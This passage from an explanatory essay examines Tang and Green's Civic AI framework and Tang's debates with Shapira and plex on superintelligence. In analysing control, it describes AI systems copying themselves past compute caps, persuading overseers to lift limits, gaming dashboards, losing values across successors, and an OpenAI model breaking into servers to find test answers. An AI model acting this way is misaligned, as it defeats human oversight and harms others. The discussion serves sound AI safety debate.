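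The same page has the bot look for proposals that bridge groups, which fits care ethics less well because a proposal that everyone accepts may leave the most urgent need unmet. Renters want cash for lost wages and homeowners want money for property damage, so the bot suggests pooling funds to clear debris and mould. Both groups approve, but the renters still haven't got their wages.

Responsiveness lets the people affected contest a result and force a repair. It catches failures that the 25% trigger would miss. If speakers of one language make 4% of the claims in every district and the bot denies them all, the overall denial rate rises only from 15% to about 18%. In the story on Civic AI's page on responsiveness, such a group reports that the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. The project pays local organisations to write a translation test, which the bot fails. The bot then sends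 uncertain translations to bilingual staff, and any new version must pass the test before launch. This connects the first four principles in a cycle, because the appeals have revealed a need that the original listening exercise missed.

The main measure of responsiveness is "trust-under-loss", which is whether people trust the system more after a bad outcome and an attempt to repair it. This is a demanding test because the people surveyed are those with the most reason to be angry. But a good apology can raise trust without improving the next decision, and people who gave up on their claims may never answer the survey.

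Solidarity applies to the wider market, where governments and developers should make cooperation more profitable than locking users in, through portable data, shared safety tools and a registry that confirms an AI agent acts for a real person without revealing who. A city could then switch flood-bot suppliers without losing its records, and other cities could reuse the translation test. Tang and Green would publish an index of how much support a system gets from opposing groups. Checking how easily people can leave a system would also be useful.

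Symbiosis is about how an AI system's work ends or passes to another operator. On Civic AI's page on symbiosis, the flood-bot's licence covers only flood relief and lasts six weeks, and the city keeps personal data for 90 days unless people agree to transfer it. Longer-lived systems practise a handover twice a year, and success means that another operator can take over without losing anything important. But complex appeals in the flood-bot's case can take 30 days, so someone who files one after day 12 may still be waiting when the bot shuts down. The housing office inherits the records and models, so the city may keep using the technology after the bot's licence expires.

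### The Kami

Tang and Green use the name Civic AI for systems like this, which a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each one a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that look after a single river, forest or tree. (They also spell it out as "Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence".)

Tang says developers must engineer limits into a Kami, because software does not naturally keep to its own domain as a river spirit does. Tang lists caps on resources, expiry dates, agreements not to expand, and fresh democratic approval for any change of scope. Two further principles govern relations between Kamis. Federation means that they follow shared rules, much as countries follow trade treaties. Subsidiarity means that the most local level able to solve a problem deals with it. A regional system may step in if the local one fails on a matter of safety or livelihood, but its operators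 must record why and for how long.

This design limits the damage from any one failure, since a hijacked flood-bot would have no access to the schools. It also responds to Buterin's warning at the project's conference in March 2026 that a few dominant models could flatten the world's differences, as reported in RadicalxChange's *Civic AI launches at Oxford* (2026).

Whoever administers the computer can usually raise a cap, so the limits depend on who controls the hardware. In a March 2026 talk, Tang described running a Kami on a plane with no internet connection. When asked to write about democracy, it wrote about listening, as could be expected because Tang and others had raised it on their own writing. This shows that an individual can run a private model, which is much easier than getting a whole town to govern one. The project has become more careful about this difference. In June 2026,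 Civic AI's home page stated that communities govern Kamis and shut them down. It now states that Kamis are designed so that communities can do this, and warns that local scope is "not proof of community control".

### Vertical and horizontal alignment

Tang separates two problems that people often treat as one. Vertical alignment means that an AI loyally serves its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Horizontal alignment means that many AIs and people can cooperate. When Tang posted the DeepMind talk on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader described an AI that helps a tax-software company lobby to keep tax returns difficult. Such an AI is perfectly aligned with the company but makes everyone else worse off.

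Tang and Green think nobody can solve the horizontal problem permanently, because needs and conflicts keep changing. They propose "alignment-by-process", in which people keep correcting AI systems in public, as in the flood-bot's loop. Tang links this to *Moral Boundaries*, in which Tronto argues that people kept care out of politics by treating it as a private matter. Tang believes people who govern AI repeat this mistake when they treat alignment as purely technical.

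Another LessWrong reader objected that the framework supplements existing safety work without solving the core problem. To this reader, it seemed to assume that AI was already mostly aligned, and its list of risks left out rogue AI. Tang replied that the 6-Pack addresses the horizontal class of alignment problem, which is one of two. But Tang also called the process "our primary defense against power-seeking", because it limits what a system can do rather than trying to police its motives.

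The first part of the reply accepts the objection, but the second claims too much. A cap on computing power restrains a system that can't get around it, but a more capable one might copy itself to another machine or persuade the oversight board to lift the cap. External limits are a defence against weak or cooperative systems, but against a strong and hostile one they depend on solving the vertical problem that Tang had set aside.

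The project's 2026 position is more modest. Tang and Green now write that Civic AI complements the alignment of frontier models (the most capable ones) and "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". The FAQ describes the framework as partial protection against an unbounded superintelligence, with no guarantee. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* likewise presents it as an addition to existing approaches. So the reader was right about the framework's scope. The framework is still useful within that scope, because even a well-aligned model can wrongly deny someone flood relief if a city gives it a bad rule.

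### Parochialism, paternalism and power

Tronto warned in *Moral Boundaries* that care is prone to parochialism and paternalism. Parochial carers look after those close to them and neglect everyone else. Tang and Green reply that parochialism becomes a virtue in AI, since a Kami that cares about one river won't try to manage the forest.

That deals with overreach but not with neglect, which was the complaint. A Kami that faithfully serves one town might recommend a flood wall that sends water into the next. Tronto calls the excuse for such behaviour the "taking-care-of-my-own pass", and the page on responsibility lists it among the evasions that engagement contracts should expose. The remedy would be a treaty between the towns, with a regional body to step in if lives are at risk. The second town would need to know who draws the boundaries of "local" and who has the authority to escalate,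 but the FAQ leaves both questions open.

Paternalists decide for other people what is good for them. The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out in 1995 that colonial powers had described their rule as care for the people they colonised. The 6-Pack is strongest in guarding against paternalism, because the people affected define harm, help write the tests and judge whether a repair has worked. The provider therefore can't simply declare its own care a success.

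Power within a community is a harder problem, because the people who define harm on everyone's behalf may be the ones causing it. As protections, Tang and Green propose basic rights that no assembly can trade away, appeals that don't reveal the person's identity to the public, checks that tests come from a broad range of groups, and a right to leave. But a teenager or a care-home resident often can't leave. Tang and Green would also let bodies such as tribal councils, unions and congregations negotiate which local knowledge an AI may use, and receive the payment for it. This protects communities from technology companies, but it also gives money and a veto to the people who already run those communities, which could make the problem worse.

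One LessWrong reader imagined an extreme case of the problem, in which a community's AI has persuaded every member to embrace cruelty. A commitment to basic rights suggests that the community's neighbours would have the right to intervene, but Tang and Green have not yet said who would have the authority to do so.

### Reverse Alignment and the state of the project

In August 2026 Tang and Tenzin Yangtso, a contributor to *Plurality*, presented a related project, Reverse Alignment, at a public event in Taiwan. Reverse Alignment changes the institutions and infrastructure around a model so that people can still understand, question, modify, repair and leave the systems they use, whereas ordinary alignment changes the model itself to suit people.

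Its main rule is to experiment freely where harm is reversible and to demand testing and accountability where it isn't. Tang wants a public record of which version of a model is running, who authorised it, whom it affects and where to appeal. They gave the example of an update that was meant to stop a chatbot from worsening some users' psychosis but left other users feeling it had lost all its empathy. A version history would let both groups see what had changed, though someone would still have to choose between their interests.

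Tang applies the same rule to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tang would rather live with a flood of disinformation than let three companies decide what counts as real, considering the first reversible and the second irreversible. But releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Applying the rule therefore requires judging which irreversible outcome is worse.

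Other proposals are more concrete. Tang suggests buying the model and the software that steers it from different suppliers, so that each supplier has a reason to record the other's faults. Taiwan's digital ministry had a similar procurement rule. Services could also copy the cord on Japanese production lines that lets any worker slow or stop the line. Tang also warned that a human signature isn't enough, because a persuasive AI learns what the person signing likes to see.

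Tang's translation software shows how far local ownership can go at present. It runs offline on a model that Thomson Reuters adapted from a British one, itself based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Tang said the British developers had retrained Qwen on principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A community can adapt such a model to its own language for far less than it would cost to build one. But the adapted model keeps any flaw that the retraining missed, and a thousand Kamis built on Qwen would be less diverse than they looked.

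Several parts of the wider programme exist. Taiwan has used assemblies, placed participation officers in its ministries and required signatures on advertisements, but most of this came before the 6-Pack and can't count as a test of it. Tang's team at ROOST, an open-source online safety project, worked with OpenAI to release a moderation model that applies rules a community writes in plain language. Tang and Green publish a listening tool, which has returned written answers to 266 questions from 18 rooms, and instructions for running a Kami on a laptop. A project in long-term care has produced a shared definition of responsible AI, an early step towards a working system.

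The full engagement contract, with its compensation fund and automatic pauses, is still a proposal, and so are treaties between Kamis. The project's pages on responsibility, competence and responsiveness illustrate their methods with the invented flood-bot and report no trial of the complete loop. Wiley is due to publish Tang and Green's book in early 2027. Green and Tang (2025) announced it as *The 6-Pack of Care, Exercising Civic Care in AI Governance*.

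Tang presented the framework at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, in November 2026, in a talk built from the audience's questions. One theme was whether code or people should uphold shared norms. The flood-bot needs both, because software can enforce a six-week limit, but a person has to notice that the reason for rejecting bank statements makes no sense.

In a talk at Oxford in May 2026, Tang proposed judging Civic AI by whether it increases a community's capacity to care for itself and others. By that standard, a fast and accurate flood-bot would fail if it left residents less able to organise relief on their own. To test for this effect, researchers would have to compare towns that had used the bot with similar towns that had not, preferably after the next flood.

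## Tang's debates on superintelligence and AI policy, 2025 to 2026

Tang and Green don't claim to have solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This is the problem that worries many AI safety researchers most. Tang takes the danger seriously, and in 2023 was among the first to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Around the turn of 2026, Tang stood by the statement on the programme *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, expects people to lose control of a superintelligence. The transcript is on SayIt, a public archive of speeches and conversations.

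Tang accepted most of Shapira's view of what machines could do. Tang agreed that a data centre the size of a city block could surpass everyone alive today combined, and that AI might improve itself very fast. They also agreed that the best possible program could, if told to, design tiny machines that devour the Earth. Tang called themselves a "foomer" (from "foom", slang for a sudden leap in AI's abilities) but not a "doomer". Tang and Shapira disagreed about how to judge the risk and what to do about it.

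### Why Tang won't give a probability

Asked for the probability of catastrophe, Tang answered "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. They gave this formula:

risk = capability ÷ visibility

Visibility means how well people can see what happens inside a system. Tang thinks capability is rising fast while visibility into today's models is close to zero, so the calculation has no answer.

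Taken literally, the formula suggests that the risk is enormous, not unknown. Dividing a positive number by something close to zero gives a very large number. A computer returns "not a number" for zero divided by zero, and nobody thinks AI's capability is zero.

Tang also said that the evidence fits every outcome equally well, so the honest range is 0% to 100% and the midpoint of 50% is "cosmetic". Shapira replied that even very wide uncertainty rules some answers out. A range of 10% to 90%, which he credits to the safety researcher Jan Leike, runs from odds of 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour. A risk of one in a million means odds of 999,999 to 1 against, and he argued that anyone who believes that is claiming to know a great deal. Tang would not say that such a person was wrong.

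Shapira has the stronger argument here. If Tang's uncertainty really is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the chance that the true figure is below one in a million is itself one in a million, and the probability to use in any decision is the average, 50%. Tang was willing to put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. Tang said nuclear risk is easier to interpret because somebody has to launch the missile. That could justify a narrower range for nuclear war, but it doesn't explain why Tang wouldn't put AI risk above even 1%.

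Tang also has a practical reason, a worry that belief in a high figure could become self-fulfilling if people feel doomed and stop trying. Shapira replied that fear might equally make people fight, and Tang agreed that some fear is useful. Tang's own childhood supports Shapira's point. When Tang was five, doctors gave them about a 50% chance of surviving until heart surgery, and Tang responded by recording what they learned each day so that others could use it.

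### The case that limits won't last

An alignment researcher who goes by plex challenged Tang on more technical grounds in 2025. After disagreeing in the comments on Tang's LessWrong post, the two held a call and published an edited transcript. They mainly discussed whether bounded systems such as Kamis, whose resources and scope are capped, can survive alongside unbounded ones.

The first objection is that AI-run companies that look after people will be outcompeted by those that don't. Suppose two such companies start out equal. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on looking after people and grows by 8%. After a century the first is about six times as large as the second, and fast AI could produce the same gap much sooner. Requiring every company to look after people doesn't solve this, because each will do it as cheaply as it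 can. Tang accepted the premise, saying that "a maximizing agent beats satisficing agents by default" (a satisficing agent stops when a result is good enough).

Tang has since described a similar process in the history of the internet. In SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026), they recalled that engineers who took months to perfect a protocol's security could find that a worse one had already spread. The web got encryption later, but the upgrade took years, and the fear about superintelligence is that nobody will have that long to fix the first version.

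A second objection is that limits may erode as AI systems build their successors. In plex's example, developers use Claude 7 to build Claude 8 and accidentally remove something that made Claude 7 friendly. Even if each new version has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's good values, the chance that they survive 100 versions is only about 37%. Researchers call this the tiling problem, and plex thinks solving it takes a general theory of how values survive self-improvement. Without one, a reasonably powerful system will tend to seek more influence and outgrow its limits.

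Tang proposed public dashboards of what people want, with measures such as "polarization per minute", so that everyone could see when AI was drifting away from human preferences. A third objection, to this proposal, was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. A sufficiently capable AI could make every dashboard look good while people lost control in ways the dashboards didn't cover. plex allowed that good metrics might keep AI safe up to a higher level of capability, but if capability is growing exponentially, that may add little time.

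People might hand over one decision after another because it is convenient and helps them win, until they have little influence left. This requires no villain or sudden takeover, and plex thinks it could take only a few years.

### Tang's answers to plex

Tang relied partly on d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's idea of speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as software mathematically proven to be secure. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Tang said that stopping rogue developers would be almost trivial if defence had the advantage. Because it doesn't yet, Tang would start with communities that can defend themselves and have the larger players enforce the same norms on everyone else.

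Tang gave Shapira a working example from Taiwan. People report new kinds of scam advertisement, and an AI system recognises repeats, asks the celebrity in the picture whether the advertisement is genuine, and gets fakes taken down. This works well against criminals using ordinary tools. But d/acc resolves plex's objection only if defence stays ahead as AI improves, and a system clever enough to find better defences can probably find better attacks too. The larger players would also have to know who was breaking the rules, and plex argued that hiding an unbounded system is much easier than detecting one.

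Tang's best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including Freon, a refrigerant. plex said manufacturers gave up Freon because they had reasonably good replacements and it cost them little. Tang replied that the replacements were not ready when governments set the deadline, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. Tang thinks a similar commitment could push AI companies towards bounded systems.

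This partly answers the objection by showing that governments can restrict a profitable product before a cheap alternative exists, but it doesn't show that they would do so with AI. A country that secretly kept making Freon gained a little money, whereas one that secretly built an unbounded AI might gain power over all the others. As plex pointed out, nobody has yet held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Tang also argued that bounded systems could earn better returns because customers want AI they can steer. That may be true of many products now, but plex's claim is about what happens when a less restricted system can run a whole company better than its owner.

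The two also discussed what a superintelligence should aim for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Tang told Shapira that simulated people might deliberate for billions of subjective years in five minutes and reach conclusions that look alien to the living. Tang prefers Coherent Blended Volition, which they trace to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In this approach, people work out over time how their different wishes can coexist, with AI as a facilitator, which Tang said doesn't mean averaging those wishes.

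Blending has an advantage, because people who took part in each step are more likely to recognise the result as their own. But it addresses how to choose goals, while plex's main worry was whether a powerful system would keep to the goals it was given. It also may not guarantee good goals, and plex suspected that two centuries of blending without firm protection for individual agency could lead to a world that would horrify people today.

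Tang's most convincing reply came when plex suggested that blending might be a way to reach a solution rather than the solution itself. Tang said that a well-coordinated humanity would stop if it found that the next step in AI was impossible to take safely. Both regarded this as a good outcome. Tang also wanted the work to bring benefits along the way, such as less polarisation, because politicians rarely keep funding precautions that have no visible benefit.

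Tang ended the call by saying they had "managed to align on everything", which overstated their agreement. In a later comment, plex still expected that people would need an alignment theory that works at any level of capability before they build strong AI agents. But plex also ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches anyone had taken, because it could help people find such a theory or a way around the problem. So plex endorsed Tang's methods as a way to prepare for superintelligence but did not accept that they would control one.

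### "We, the people" as the superintelligence

Tang often says that the superintelligence we need already exists and is "we, the people". In a talk in May, Tang (2026) asked whether new technologies would amplify this intelligence or "crowd it out". Tang compared the bad outcome, where AI keeps people's attention by enraging them, to a wildfire, and the good one to a campfire that a small community tends.

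Part of the claim is true. Thousands of people working together can design and manufacture an advanced chip, which no individual could do alone. The claim also expresses a preference for AI that helps people cooperate over AI that replaces them. Neither point is evidence that groups of people will keep up with machines. Tang agreed with Shapira about the city-block data centre, so the claim cannot be read as denying that machines could overtake humanity.

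Tang also predicts that systems such as Community Notes could get "exponentially stronger" as AI does, so that people and AI become a superintelligence together. But AI could still pull far ahead of coordination, even if both grow exponentially. If AI's capability doubled every six months and people's ability to coordinate doubled every year, AI would have gained a 32-fold lead after five years. Coordination also includes work that AI can't do for people without taking the decision away from them. If reading and arguing took up a tenth of the time in a citizens' assembly, and AI made everything else instantaneous, the assembly would run only ten times faster, however good the AI became.

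Shapira pressed this point by imagining that Claude reached version 90 within a week. Tang replied with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that crops domesticated farmers, though farmers are thousands of times faster than their crops. Shapira pointed out that people have bred apples into something very different from their ancestors and may one day manufacture them without seeds. Tang answered that the apple could be a passenger on the aeroplane and doesn't have to cling to the outside.

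Tang had given plex a similar argument about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that descend from free-living bacteria. Mitochondria and apples are awkward examples for an advocate of democracy, because mitochondria survived by becoming components of something else and apples have no say in what happens to the orchard. Tang's own principles require much more than survival, since the people affected by a system must be able to object and to switch it off.

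### The demand for inspectable AI

Tang's main technical hope is for AI that people can see into, a "glass horse" in place of a Trojan one. They blame much of today's uncertainty on the transformer, the design behind most large language models. When a transformer processes a word, attention lets it draw on all the earlier words, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Older recurrent networks compress the text into a memory of fixed size. Tang considers these much easier to inspect and hopes that newer designs with a similar memory, such as Manifest AI's Power Retention, can match the best transformers. They want only inspectable designs to be deployed, and they promised Shapira a "real number" for the risk once one exists.

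A smaller memory gives researchers less to examine, but they still have to work out what its contents mean. A recurrent network also stores its information as long lists of unlabelled numbers. Replacing attention doesn't make the network's other layers, which hold much of what a model has learned, any easier to interpret.

Tang acknowledged to Shapira that researchers can already measure some of a transformer's internals, though they can't reliably interpret them. This partial visibility weakens Tang's case for giving no estimate at all. Tang also conceded that inspectable alternatives were not yet commercially available, so policymakers can't count on having them before they must decide about the next model.

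Tang came close to giving an estimate anyway. They told Shapira there was about an even chance that developers could build leading models without attention within two years. They also said that if humanity stayed with a design that left no place for people, "we're certainly doomed". Together, these statements imply a substantial risk unless a replacement design arrives in time and companies adopt it.

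### Red lines and an off switch

Tang has signed a declaration calling for red lines, limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Tang would begin with small ones, such as making platforms liable for paid deception, as practice for larger ones in international treaties. They likewise expect small disasters to come first and teach people to prepare for big ones, as the SARS outbreak prepared Taiwan for COVID-19. Shapira thought this would work if humanity had a century to learn by trial and error. A further difficulty, which plex raised about experiments in simulated worlds, is that a weak system may behave very differently from one that knows it can defeat the people testing it.

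Shapira then asked whether governments should build an off switch into AI chips now, so that the leading countries could vote to use it if things went wrong. Tang called this defensible but politically improbable. They compared it to proposing a stop button for all refrigeration before scientists knew how fast the ozone layer was thinning. Tang would rather fund better measurement and safer alternatives first.

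The comparison doesn't address Shapira's request, which was for the means to stop rather than a decision to stop. Tang's reasoning elsewhere supports him. Tang told him that Taiwan began preparing its pandemic response right after SARS, without knowing when the next virus would come. Civic AI is by definition AI that a community can switch off, and the imaginary flood-bot has a board that can pause it. If a city needs to be able to pause a bot that handles relief payments, it is hard to see why governments shouldn't prepare the means to stop a superintelligence.

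Shapira suspected that Tang's reluctance reflected a private estimate of around 10%. Tang denied it, but deciding whether to build the switch requires at least a rough probability, because building it is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

### Who should set the pace?

In 2026 Tang moved closer to supporting limits on the most advanced AI. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In remarks at a Tokyo workshop, published by SayIt, Tang read the letter as a call to stop training AI "as slaves" and to think of AI systems as "agents of love".

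The request that Tang quoted concerns the speed of automated AI research and doesn't mention love. Tang adapted it to their own argument against Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of machines that pursue a goal regardless of the harm. Tang said that language models instead start by learning from what people have shared on sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub. In their view, companies then undermine this start by training models to pass tests, which teaches them to cheat. If a company announces that it has shut down a misbehaving model, the news may enter later models' training data and teach them to hide misbehavior.

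Tang's example was an OpenAI model that broke into another company's servers to find the answers to a test. The case also supports Bostrom, since a system that breaks into servers for a higher score is pursuing a goal despite great harm to others, however that pursuit began. Tang also insists that reducing the risk starts with measuring it, which is in tension with their attack on evaluations.

Tang described competition in AI between the United States and China as two pressures that increase each other. American companies must stay ahead to justify their investment, while Chinese developers release nearly equal models openly to win users. If the finish line is AI that builds its own successors without human help, Tang said, the race is towards a cliff, and it doesn't matter who gets there first. Tang wants countries to treat AI as a "mission", in which a leader can bring others along.

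By September Tang was stressing the need for an agreement between countries. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) noted that Anthropic had promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site and that OpenAI had quickly followed. Tang welcomed these pledges but argued that international cooperation was still necessary because whoever stops first would be at a disadvantage. This closely resembles plex's argument that competition punishes restraint.

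A week later, Tang set out a policy on Japanese television. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), they compared AI to transport, which ranges from bicycles to rockets. They said that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power that would go into "unknown territory" should go to these safe areas instead. They also said that society's ability to check AI must keep up with what AI can do, and that checking is easiest when a model has one purpose, such as folding proteins. Elsewhere, Tang has said that every model should at least be steerable and answerable.

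Tang also said that harm could be disastrous without causing extinction. If an attack permanently destroyed the tools that let countries work together online, the next pandemic could do many times more damage. Tang contrasted this with the Morris worm, a program that disabled a sizeable share of the early internet, which then recovered.

Moving computing power away from unknown territory is a stronger policy than it first appears, because someone must decide where that territory begins, find out who is training what, and be able to stop them. An off switch would need much of the same machinery. It is also hard to set the boundary according to how a model is used, because one general model can translate a letter, write software and help design its successor. A rule based on how developers train a model and what it can do would be easier to enforce than a list of safe uses.

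Tang's wider programme suggests that the public should help draw that boundary. In October, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang for *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Frazier started from the premise that demand for AI regulation had surged, but that polls show only broadly which rules people would accept and who should make them. An assembly can go further because its members hear evidence and must address one another's objections, as members of Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements did.

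Others disagree about how much an assembly should decide. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that an assembly representing humanity's diversity and independent of companies and governments could set the speed of AI development. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, prefers a narrower role in which citizens set the values at the start and later review whether institutions have kept to them.

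The narrower role suits the problem better, since no legislature could turn a global assembly's proposals into law. Citizens are well placed to say how much danger they would accept in return for faster medical research, and they might set the limit at a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Someone would then have to determine whether the next model exceeded that limit, and Tang argues that nobody can do so until developers build models whose inner workings people can examine.
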